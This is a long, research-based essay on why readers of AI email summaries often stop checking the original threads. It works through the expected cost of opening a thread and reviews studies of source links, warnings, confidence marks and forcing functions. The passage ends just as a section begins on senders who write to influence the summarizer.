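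The same thing could happen to someone who checks summaries. In the Copilot experiment, Dillon and colleagues found that workers without Copilot spent an average of 1.16 minutes on each email they read. At that rate, if one summary in 50 has a serious error and each covers a single email, Lena would spend 58 minutes reading for each error she had a chance to find. As summaries improve, she would read more emails between errors and become less likely to notice an error when she reached one.

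### Trust grows when nothing seems to go wrong

Lena will probably conclude from her own experience that the summaries are better than they are. Suppose 5% of them contain a serious error, and she notices one in five of these without opening the thread. She notices something wrong with 1% of her summaries, so there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that she will read 50 without noticing any problem. If she opened every thread and caught every error, that chance would be only 8% (0.95⁵⁰).

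Users don't always discover an AI's mistake when they act on it. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024), 16 people used AI assistants for help with PowerPoint and Excel. They often followed incorrect instructions word for word and didn't realize the instructions were the problem. With email, the harm may appear weeks later or never be noticed.

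*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, presented in October 2026) examines how trust affects people's willingness to stop checking. In the study, 56 people at an Italian technical university, most of them computer science students, judged AI answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task in future, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully.

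When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a more hands-off option were about 15 times higher. The odds also rose by 22% with each successive video, even after the researchers accounted for trust. At that rate, the odds would be 3.3 times higher by the seventh video than at the first. Chiatti and colleagues treat this rise as exploratory, because fatigue or growing familiarity could explain it, and some participants saw the videos in a fixed order.

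However, trust didn't always lead people to give up checking. Participants gave the highest trust rating 64 times, and in 37 of those cases they still said they would verify the AI's work. But the task was imaginary, so saying this took no effort.

Users who intend to check the original messages can stop as they come to trust the summaries. In November 2026, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote in *Blame My AI Agent* (Siegler, 2026) that he was testing Muse, dots and Claude Duet, which each sent him a morning summary of his inbox. At first he didn't trust them, so he checked the inbox himself as well. "A few months in" (Muse, the oldest of the three, had been public for eleven weeks), he had become comfortable leaving it to the agents because they seemed very good at identifying what mattered.

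While Siegler was still checking his inbox against the agents' lists, he had good evidence of how well they worked. Once he stopped, he could no longer tell whether they were still as good. He still rejects every reply the agents draft, because he wants to know what they are telling people in his name. He could spot a badly worded reply by reading the draft, but he would have no way to notice an email the agents never mentioned unless he checked his inbox. His account is one man's experience and can't show how many users do the same.

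### What people say about checking

In surveys, people say they check AI output fairly often, but their answers vary so much that they are hard to interpret. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about using ChatGPT and similar systems. Of those who used them, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 14 respondents (just over 1%) said they always verified a chatbot's answers, 39 said they never did, and the remaining 94.7% were somewhere in between. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

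The surveys asked different people different questions, which may explain part of the spread. But some of Ryser and colleagues' participants contradicted themselves, saying both that they always verified what the AI told them and that they relied uncritically on its summaries. Perhaps they saw a chatbot's facts as something to look up, but its summaries as shorter versions of texts they already had. After seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey, one participant said she trusted ChatGPT even less now, "especially because I had a lot of texts summarized".

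Web search records suggest that people overstate how often they check sources. In Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, which covered six countries, a third of people who had seen AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. If that third searched as often as everyone else but clicked only one time in ten, and nobody else ever clicked, the overall rate would still be about 3% of visits, three times the rate in Pew Research Center's browsing data. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different people, but the gap is large.

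The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports later survey data from the Reuters Institute, covering 27 countries and regions, in which only 4% of people said they always or often clicked from a chatbot to the original source. That is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who never get news from a chatbot.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) also found, in a survey of knowledge workers, that those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output. Like the other studies, the survey is limited by its reliance on people's own accounts, and it can't show whether the confidence or the less critical thinking came first.

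### When reading the thread isn't worth it

Not checking can also be a sensible choice. In Bono's trial, following the agent made analysts worse at catching the one dangerous email it called harmless, an error planted for the trial, but better at almost everything else. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails it had cleared, compared with 65% for those without the agent. Including the planted error, they were right about roughly 17 of the 20 emails the agent called harmless, compared with 13 for the others.

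We can work out when Lena should open a thread from four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the summary contains an error that would cost her something.
- *d* is the chance that she would catch the error by reading the thread.
- *L* is what the error would cost her if she didn't catch it.
- *c* is the cost of reading the thread, in the same units as *L*.

If she doesn't read the thread, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she does, she pays *c* and may still miss the error, so her expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Reading is the better choice when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

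*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious error, she would catch 90% of these errors by reading the thread, and reading it takes 60 seconds. She should then open the thread only if *L* exceeds 60/(0.02 × 0.9), or about 3,333 seconds, which means a mistake would lose her more than about 56 minutes or an amount of money she values equally. The table shows how this threshold changes with other assumptions.

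| Chance of a costly error | Chance of catching it | Reading time | Loss that justifies reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 1 minute | 56 minutes |
| 10% | 90% | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1 minute | 18.5 hours |
| 2% | 33% | 1 minute | 2.5 hours |
| 2% | 90% | 5 minutes | 4.6 hours |

Misreading most email leads to much smaller losses than these. If Lena misreads a thread about where to have lunch, she might waste ten minutes, so she is right not to open it. Reading her discard pile would be an even worse use of her time. Only 2 of its 1,900 messages matter, so even if she read each one in ten seconds and recognized 90% of the important ones, reading the pile would be worthwhile only if she would lose about three hours, on average, by missing an important message.

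The catch rate in the fourth row is close to that of the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies, and may be more realistic than 90%. The low-prevalence effect also means that *p* and *d* can fall together. If errors drop from 10% to 1% of summaries, and Lena's chance of catching one drops from 90% to 60% because she has stopped expecting them, the threshold rises from 11 minutes to 2.8 hours. A more accurate assistant can therefore give her a good reason to check less often and also make her worse at catching errors when she does check.

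The rule leaves out two benefits of checking. When Lena opens a thread, she learns something about how reliable the summaries are, which helps her decide whether to check later ones. Early checks are therefore more useful than late ones, so it was reasonable for Siegler to check a lot at first and less later. The rule also counts only the reader's losses, not the sender's. Siegler tells people who haven't heard from him to blame his agent, but they still have to wait for an answer or write again.

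### The summary hides the stakes too

The rule's main weakness is that Lena must estimate *p* and *L* before opening the thread, when most of what she knows about it comes from the summary.

One of Ryser and colleagues' participants described a similar rule. They were more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have a greater impact, if they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. That works fairly well for questions put to a chatbot, since someone who asks about the dose of a medicine already knows that the answer matters. But Lena didn't ask Joan about a form, and she can't judge how much missing it would matter if she doesn't know it exists.

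Suppose Lena receives summaries of 100 threads. She would lose five hours if she misunderstood any one of 10 of them, and five minutes for any of the other 90. Two of the summaries are bad, so the overall error rate is 2%, as before. Both describe high-stakes threads but leave out the condition or deadline that put those hours at risk. Lena follows the rule and opens the 8 threads whose summaries show that a lot is at stake, and all 8 summaries turn out to be accurate. She skips the other 92 because they look trivial, so she misses both bad summaries even though she applied the rule correctly. After 8 checks without an error, she may even decide that she can check less.

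Not every error works this way. If a summary invents a $200 rush fee, the amount itself gives her a reason to look.

Lena can partly avoid this by using information that doesn't come from the summary. She knows the program files are due this week, so she could decide in advance to open every thread from the printer until Wednesday, regardless of their summaries. She needs only the sender's name and the date to follow this rule. Like a whitelist, though, it won't help with a stranger's email.

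### Compared with someone reading unaided

Few people read every email with care, so comparing Lena with someone who does would be unfair. With 158 emails to open in an average week, workers skim, and they presumably skimmed before Copilot existed. If Lena would otherwise have skipped the printer's thread on her day of meetings, she at least learned from the summary "Deadline extended to Friday" that the deadline was under discussion. The summary left her worse off only if she would otherwise have read all five emails. The software can also do better than the user, as AI Inbox did with the Android Authority reviewer's parking warning.

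Bono's trial measured what people miss without help. The analysts who worked alone caught 79% of the malicious emails, although they were professionals, had only 25 emails to judge and knew they were looking for threats. More than half of the emails they flagged were harmless. A triage system that misses a fifth of the important mail would have done about as well as they did.

Bono also estimated what would happen if analysts read only the emails the agent had labeled malicious and trusted it on the rest, which is how the product normally works. With an agent that made no mistakes, they would catch 88% of the malicious emails. With an agent that caught only 80% of them, the analysts would catch 70%, which wasn't significantly different from what they caught unaided once he adjusted for their experience. Even then, in a queue where a fifth of the emails were malicious, they would find about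 three times as many malicious emails per minute.

He concludes that having people read the emails the agent has cleared has little benefit, because they mostly agree with it anyway, but his own numbers give reason to doubt this. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts still caught it 54% of the time. If the agent misses 20% of malicious emails, having analysts also read the cleared ones would raise the share caught from 70% to about 81%. In the trial, 1 in 20 of those cleared emails was malicious. By the rule above, reading them is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than about 37 times as much as reading one email (1/(0.05 × 0.54)), leaving aside the harmless emails that analysts would wrongly flag. At a minute or two per email, reading 37 emails takes roughly an hour of an analyst's time, and a stolen password can easily cost a company more than that.

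## Do source links, warnings and confidence marks lead people to check?

Whether Lena should open a thread depends partly on *c*, the effort of reading it, and *p*, the chance that its summary contains a serious error. A source link reduces the effort by taking her straight to the passage behind a statement. A warning reminds her that the summary may be wrong, and a confidence mark suggests where. Some designs make people think before they see the AI's answer. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly on chatbots and long documents. People who say they trust an AI less don't always check it more.

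### Links help people who are already looking

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links between patients' medical records and AI summaries of them. The tool showed the summary beside the record and highlighted the matching passage when a reader hovered over a phrase in the summary. One summary mentioned extra tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but the linked passage listed her hypertension as stable, with instructions to continue as before.

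Twenty people completed the study, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council. Each answered four questions about records whose summaries contained errors that GPT-4 had actually made, two with the links and two without. Each question had five options, any number of which could be right, so a guess had about a 3% chance of being correct. People answered 28 of 40 questions correctly with the links (70%) and 5 of 40 without them (12.5%). They took an average of 1.8 minutes with the links and 2.9 without. On four more questions, about summaries that doctors had verified, they scored 90% with the links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

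People who got seven in eight answers wrong without the links were about as confident as when they had the links and got most answers right.

The links made a large difference, but the researchers gave everyone in the study questions designed so that answering them required noticing where the summary and the record disagreed. When Lena reads "team agreed", nobody has asked her whether Marcus agreed. The study therefore shows that links help people who are already checking, but it didn't test whether links prompt people to check. It also covered only contradictions and unsupported additions, because those were the errors GPT-4 had made in the summaries.

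The links weren't always right. Doctors reviewed 159 and found 129 completely correct, 18 with small differences in meaning and 12 wrong, mostly because the summary contained a hallucination. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false statement look supported. Doctors could fix such links by hand, but they took 10 to 25 minutes to check a typical 150-word summary against a 300-word record, which is too long for any mail provider to spend on every thread.

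### A citation can reassure people who never open it

People use links much less when they have no set question to answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group. For some participants in the citation groups, the researchers replaced the real links with random ones from other people's questions.

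Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Random citations could have this effect because few people checked. Participants checked a citation on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, just under 10%, and "checking" meant hovering over a number to see a web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once, and those 83 checked an average of 2.3 of their ten answers.

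People who checked also reported less trust. Ding and colleagues expected this, because someone who trusts a source has less reason to monitor it. But hovering over a citation and finding an unrelated website may also reduce trust, so the correlation doesn't show which came first.

If email users behave similarly, a small number beside "team agreed" could make Lena less likely to open the thread. She might take the number as a sign that the statement has support, without checking what the support is.

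*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable evidence. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered objective questions with an AI's help, and they relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, unless the explanation contradicted itself.

The two results are compatible. Ding and colleagues measured how much people trusted answers in general, while Kim and colleagues counted how often people followed a wrong answer. Citations could make most readers a little more trusting and still keep the few who open the right one from following a wrong answer. The tasks also differed, because Kim and colleagues' participants had a correct answer to find. Lena is in a similar position when she looks up a deadline she already knows about, but when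 she skims forty summaries after a day of meetings, she probably behaves more like the people who hovered over one citation in ten.

### Lower trust without different behavior

More detailed links might give people a stronger reason to check. Martin-Boyle, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested this with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. They edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words on four Mars exploration papers, and could question a chatbot about the papers as they worked. They did one task with ordinary source links, which showed the original text behind a sentence, and the other with PaperTrail, which splits both the chatbot's answers and the papers into separate claims and matches them. Teal marks claims that the answer includes, and red marks relevant claims that it omits.

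With PaperTrail, trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, or 0.44 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small to medium effect. To see whether behavior changed too, Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much of each draft people kept:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

The formula ignores minor words such as "the" and gives scores from close to 0 for a completely rewritten draft to 1 for an unchanged one. The average was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, so people using PaperTrail kept about as much of the AI's text even though they trusted the AI less.

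Participants clicked on the source features an average of 12.5 times with PaperTrail and 8.3 times with the other tool. The researchers call this difference "marginally significant", but a gap at least this large would appear about 14% of the time even if the tools did not differ, which is above the usual limit of 5%. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and some of the clicks may have come from confusion.

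Time pressure may explain much of the result. The researchers suggested about twenty minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." People reading email between meetings have even less time.

But someone who checks a draft carefully, finds nothing wrong and leaves it alone gets the same reliance score as someone who never reads it. Nobody assessed whether the edited drafts were more accurate, so PaperTrail may have helped in ways the score didn't measure. A study with 26 people could also miss a modest change in behavior. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who took part, including some who rushed through the tasks without using the tools. This makes sense for a test of the tools, but people in a hurry are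 the ones who tend not to use source links.

If PaperTrail gave people too much to read, a shorter passage might work better. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents a method that looks for the smallest part of a document that still produces the same answer. It removes sentences and asks the model the same question again, stopping when removing any one of the remaining sentences would change the answer. The remaining text was usually between 3% and 12% of the document.

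Eight people judged these passages on four documents, including police reports and legal papers. They rated the passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages found by a similarity search. They said 82% of the minimal passages contained the right amount of information, compared with 21% of the others. But the study didn't test whether anyone caught more errors.

A minimal passage can also hide what an incomplete answer leaves out. Suppose Lena asks when the printer can take the files, and the model answers "Friday". The method might keep only Joan's sentence offering Friday if she gets the form. It would drop her next sentence, "Otherwise the old deadline stands", and Marcus's email asking Lena not to sign the form until Ruth has read it, because the model would still answer "Friday" without them. Lena would see the condition about the form but not Marcus's request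 to wait before signing it.

### The same warning on every summary

Google warns users about errors, but mostly where they won't be looking when they read a summary. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* repeats the notice about inaccurate suggestions near the end of a long list of instructions, and also tells users there not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. An earlier version of the page included a tip to click "Sources" to see which files Gemini had used for a response, but the later version doesn't.

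Google also presents citations as a safeguard. Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Blake Barnes, who leads the Gmail product, for *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*, and reports that features such as AI Overviews provide exact citations so that users can verify the original source. But Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* tells users that the feature "eliminates the need to review individual messages", and mentions neither citations nor the possibility of a mistake. Users who believe that claim have no reason to follow the citations.

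Experiments on warnings have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomized trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". But Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025) as evidence that a simple disclaimer can be effective if it stays on the screen. Apple's red warning about news summaries appeared on the setup screen, so it wouldn't meet that condition.

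A more basic problem with general warnings is that they don't help Lena choose which threads to open. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error and all of them carry the same notice, a summary with the notice still has a 2% chance of containing one. She can open every thread, which defeats the purpose of having summaries, or open none. A warning could still be useful if she had assumed that summaries were never wrong, but only until it corrected that assumption.

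Even a warning that states the error rate may not be enough. The security analysts in Bono's trial knew how often the agent's all-clears were wrong, and they still missed almost half of the planted malicious emails. The trial had no group that saw the verdicts without this warning, so the warning may still have helped.

### What a model's confidence measures

Confidence marks seem to solve this problem because they vary from one statement to the next. A mail program could shade the words the model was least sure of, and Lena could check only those.

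The usual measure comes from the way a language model writes. At each step it gives every possible next word (more precisely, every token) a probability, and then picks one:

confidence in a word = P(word | the thread and the summary so far)

A word can have a low probability because the model is guessing or because several words would do equally well. In "The printer will take the files on Friday", the model might give "take" a probability of 40% and "accept" 35%. That split would reflect a choice of wording rather than uncertainty about what Joan offered, but a program that shaded low-probability words would still draw Lena's attention to the harmless verb.

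Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by comparing meanings. They have the model answer the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate how spread out the groups are:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group × ln of that share)

If six of ten answers give Friday as the deadline and four give Thursday, the entropy is 0.67, a sign of uncertainty. If all ten give Friday, even in different words, the entropy is 0.

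Neither measure is much help in finding what a summary leaves out. Suppose the model writes "The printer will take the files on Friday" and drops the condition. Joan did write "Friday", so the model may be 97% confident in that word. The summary doesn't mention the form or Wednesday at noon, so there are no words to shade for them. Generating ten versions of the summary could expose an omission that happens only some of the time, since a fact that appears in six versions and not in the other four would stand out. But if all ten drop the condition, the semantic entropy is still 0 and comparing them can't reveal the omission.

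When a summary drops a condition after "Friday", the period there might have a slightly lower probability, if the model also gave some probability to continuing the sentence with "if". That would lower the probability of the whole summary, which Karkehabadi and colleagues used as a baseline, but this baseline did little better than guessing.

Confidence marks don't reliably make people check either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions, compared marks on individual words, marks on the relations within an answer, and a single rating for the whole answer. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the AI's stated uncertainty as a substitute for checking. Relation marks and whole-answer ratings also made people less confident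 in their final answers.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite other studies with better results, including one in which highlighting helped people catch errors. They also report that in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment, marks on uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down, and didn't reliably make them better at judging when to follow the AI. The studies used different tasks and marks, which may explain their different results. Marking a few words as doubtful may make the rest look safe, which could explain the increase in agreement. In an email summary, an unmarked "team agreed" would then be more convincing than it would be in a summary with no marks.

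### Making people think first

People can ignore all the measures described so far. A cognitive forcing function instead interrupts people before they can accept the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions on people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to lower its carbohydrates while keeping its flavor. A simulated AI recommended a replacement, sometimes wrongly. Some participants had to commit to their own choice before they saw the recommendation, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked to request it.

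People followed wrong recommendations significantly less often with these designs than when the AI simply presented its advice with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs, though they may need them least. A newer study, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues' *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), used partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the user. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that making people engage with an AI's explanations can leave them less satisfied. They add that people tend to work around or abandon a system that gets in their way too much.

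This approach is hard to apply to email. Someone can think about which ingredient to replace before seeing the AI's choice, because the meal is in front of her. Lena would have to read a thread to form her own view of it, so a mail program that required her to answer first would make her do the work the summary is supposed to save.

Making users wait for a summary or ask for one is easier to add. Until May 2025, users of Gmail's phone app had to tap a button to get a summary. Google probably didn't intend the button as a safeguard, but anyone who didn't tap it went on to read the thread. Automatic summary cards removed that step. They are more convenient, and users might well resent having to tap again.

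### An omission has no statement to link from

A source link leads from a statement in the summary to a passage in an email, so it can reveal an omission if the missing words are close to that passage. If Lena followed the link from "Deadline extended to Friday" to Joan's offer, she would see the condition in the same sentence. But a link from "team agreed" might lead only to Owen's "Friday works for me". Marcus's objection is in a different email, so Lena could follow every link and still not know that he had asked her not to sign the form yet.

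Suppose 20 of every 1,000 summaries contain a serious error. Ten distort the email, and the other 10 omit something that isn't near any linked passage. If Lena follows every link and catches 90% of the distortions, she finds 9 errors and misses 11. The links have made her summaries safer, but she may trust the 11 bad ones more because she has checked them.

Two of the tools also try to show omissions. In Traceable Text, a reader can hold down a key to highlight every passage of the source that the summary covers, which leaves the omissions unhighlighted. In Lena's thread, Marcus's email would stay unhighlighted. But she would have to open the thread and look at the unhighlighted text, and most of what a good summary leaves out, such as greetings and signatures, doesn't matter.

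PaperTrail's software picks out relevant claims that the answer omits and puts them in a red list, so the reader doesn't have to search the source. The list is useful only if the software chooses the right claims. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested how well the software extracts claims from scientific texts, it found 62% of the reference claims in one collection and 88% in another. It also uses the reader's question to decide which claims are relevant, but someone who glances at a summary card hasn't asked a question.

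Links, warnings and confidence marks help even less with triage, because an email that the assistant leaves out of a morning brief has no line to attach them to. If the brief lists ten emails, each with a correct link, Lena can check all ten in a few minutes and still not learn that another was left out.

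## What makes private mail harder to check than public text?

An email summary usually has one reader, so if she doesn't notice a mistake, probably nobody will. The false headline about Luigi Mangione, by contrast, had many readers, including the BBC.

### No second reader

Suppose 10,000 people receive the same faulty headline, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting and reporting the mistake. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 99.995% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If Lena's summary of Joan's email contains an equally subtle mistake, the chance is 0.1%, because only Lena reads that summary.

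Joan knows that her offer of Friday had a condition, but she never sees the summary that leaves it out. Lena sees the summary but can't tell that the condition is missing unless she opens the thread.

Replies reveal some errors. If Lena writes "Great, you'll have the files on Friday", Joan will probably ask about the form. An omitted request is less likely to be noticed, because Lena won't reply to it. If Owen hears nothing more about the form, he can't tell whether Lena is busy, has forgotten or never saw his request. Even if Joan corrects Lena, she'll assume Lena misread the email, so the summarizer's maker won't hear about the error.

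Companies that send the same email to thousands of customers can check its summary more easily, because they can send a copy to their own account and see what the summary says. Zeta Global's *Mitigating Risks of Inbox AI Summaries* (2026), a marketing firm's advice to senders, reports that inaccurate summaries alarmed some of the firm's clients so much that they changed how they code their emails.

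### The same words from a different person

Lena emails her sister Nora to suggest holding their father's birthday party at the theater instead of at Nora's house. Nora replies, "Fine, do what you want." The summary reads "Nora agrees to your plan."

Lena would read the reply differently because Nora normally writes long, chatty emails, and the last time she sent those words, the sisters didn't speak for a month. Lena would phone Nora before booking anything if she saw the reply, but she'll book the theater if she sees only the summary.

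The model's guess may be sensible. Perhaps 70 of every 100 people who answer a plan with these words mean yes, and the other 30 are angry. A model that has only the email is right most often if it guesses consent. But if Nora was angry nine of the ten times she wrote them, that guess is usually wrong for her.

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) sets out a simple model in which a speaker chooses words to suit both her meaning and the context, and leaves unsaid what the context makes clear. A listener who shares the context can recover the meaning. Lena shares Nora's context, but a summarizer that has only the thread doesn't. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of social awareness in models, likewise starts from the idea that the same words can express different intentions depending on the speaker's status, expertise and relationship with the listener.

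Most of the usual checks fail for the same reason. A second model that compared the summary "Nora agrees to your plan" with Nora's reply would probably approve it, and so would a stranger paid to label summaries. Only the two sisters know enough to see that the summary is wrong, and Nora will never see it.

Models struggle with ambiguous remarks even when they have some context. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 300 short scenes, each with a few sentences of background, the roles of the speaker and listener, and an ambiguous remark. In one scene, someone whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says that it's fine and that they can make dinner again. The models had to choose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose correctly in 25% of scenes, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On passive-aggressive remarks,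 the seven models averaged 16%. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step barely changed the overall average.

People found the task hard too. Three students labeled each scene, and all three agreed on only 14% of them. For the dinner remark, they chose sadness, surprise and joy. On average, a student matched the final answer 61% of the time, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the students' own votes usually decided the answer. The models' scores are too low because answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which affected 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. But Llama had no formatting failures and still scored only 25%, so formatting can't explain the whole gap between models and people.

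Naming an emotion is also a different task from noticing that someone has said yes without meaning it, and stronger models have come out since. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, reports that models scored well below people on earlier tests of implied meaning, but says this is likely to change as models gain memory and other sources of context. An assistant that had read ten years of Nora's email might learn what she means by "fine", but it still wouldn't have access to what the sisters had said to each other on the phone.

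Models can assess tone when asked. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that the enthusiasm in one workplace email might seem inauthentic because the email delivered disappointing news. A summarizer instructed only to list key points and tasks may not assess tone at all.

Models also tend to settle questions that the evidence leaves open. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked three models about 24 ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold for no stated reason. Only 9 of the 72 answers left the matter open. Many of the others included words such as "maybe" but still favored one explanation. The test was strict, because an answer also failed if it recommended an action that made sense under only one reading. One researcher coded all the answers, and the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

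The users in that study had asked for an interpretation, but a summary doesn't have to interpret. It could quote Nora's reply, which has as many words as "Nora agrees to your plan."

Implied requests cause similar trouble. *DRInQ* (2026), a test of what people mean by their questions, focuses on questions because they are often where wording and intent differ most. If Owen had written "Has Ruth seen the form?", he would have been asking Lena to show it to her, but a summary might report only that he had asked about Ruth. In *EmailSum* (2021), people who evaluated summaries of real email by T5, an early language model, concluded that it failed to understand the sender's main intention and the roles of different speakers. T5 is far weaker than today's models, so this result is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging current products.

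### Test mail is old, small or invented

Few real email threads are available for repeating that test with a current model. The best-known collection comes from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A federal regulator made the emails public during an investigation, as *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) explains, and the collection's curators later removed some material at employees' request. The raw collection has about 517,000 messages. In *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), only 249,000 remained after the researchers deleted duplicates, and they also filtered out automated notices about failed downloads of energy schedules.

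Another collection, Avocado, contains 938,035 emails from the mailboxes of 279 employees at a defunct technology company, according to *Smart To-Do* (2020). The EmailSum team could publish the summaries it had collected but not the Avocado threads, so other researchers have to obtain the original collection and rebuild the threads themselves.

To test a summarizer, researchers also want good summaries to compare its output with. *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization* (2021) lists four sets of email threads with human annotations. They contain 39, 40, 107 and 2,549 threads, and the largest is EmailSum. Lena's mailbox probably gains more threads in a month than the three smaller sets contain combined.

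These collections are also narrow. Enron and Avocado each show how people wrote to one another at a single company, so they are a poor guide to messages from a landlord, a school or a sister. Enron's emails are more than twenty years old and have been public for most of that time, so a model may have been trained on some of them and could do better on them than on new mail. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) notes that most widely used email collections date from before 2010. It also reports a study in which classifiers trained on older collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on newer, AI-written emails. Those were conventional phishing classifiers, so a summarizer might lose less accuracy, but a good score on old mail is still weak evidence that it will work well on current mail.

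Researchers can avoid the privacy problem by inventing an inbox, as Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) did at Microsoft for *EmailBench*. They generated 65 messages inspired by Enron's business themes, along with a calendar, contacts and task lists, and wrote 206 tasks for an email agent. They chose topics partly from aggregate data on what users of a prototype had asked for. Developers can use such data to learn what people want without seeing what their emails contain.

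The highest-scoring of eight model versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its calls to the email software succeeded technically. A search can run without an error and still retrieve the wrong messages, so a developer who monitors only technical failures will miss most of the problems.

The 33.5% figure isn't an error rate for any product, because each model attempted each task only once and the tasks covered much more than summaries. The grading is also questionable. Singh and colleagues identified 54 tasks that appeared to call for a feature or mailbox the agents couldn't access. Claude passed 48.1% of those but only 28.3% of the others, when it should have done worse on the 54 if the grades measured skill alone. Part of the reason may be that more of the 54 tasks were graded entirely by a language model.

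Microsoft has published a test in some detail, but the test doesn't show how often Copilot's own summaries leave out a deadline. Google's warnings about Gemini don't include an error rate either.

The advantage of an invented inbox is that its creator knows the right answers. If she writes "Fine, do what you want" and decides that the character is angry, she can mark a summary that says "agrees" as wrong. But the test then measures how well a model guesses her intentions, not Nora's. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a set of synthetic emails, acknowledges that such messages may have stylistic patterns that real ones lack. Its participants also saw each email on its own, without the surrounding inbox that helps people judge a message. EmailBench has only 65 messages, so it can't show whether an assistant would find two important emails among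 1,900 others.

### Why failures stay private

The most useful test set would be summaries that had misled someone. But a developer can't see what went wrong without the source message, which contains other people's words. If Lena reported the summary "Deadline extended to Friday; team agreed", she would also have to send in Joan's terms, Marcus's complaint about the fee and Owen's request.

A developer who wanted permission from everyone on an email thread would lose most four-person threads. If each person had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all four would agree only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The remaining threads would also be unrepresentative, because people are more willing to share a thread about lunch than one about a diagnosis or a debt.

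Removing names helps protect people, but it can remove the information needed to judge the summary. If a reviewer sees that Person A told Person B "Fine, do what you want", she doesn't know that they're sisters or that they recently fell out. A thumbs-down button protects privacy by recording a complaint without the message, but the developer learns only that someone was unhappy. Both methods also depend on the user noticing the error first.

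### Senders who write for the summarizer

Anyone who knows Lena's address can send text to her assistant, and some senders benefit if the assistant summarizes or ranks their messages in a particular way.

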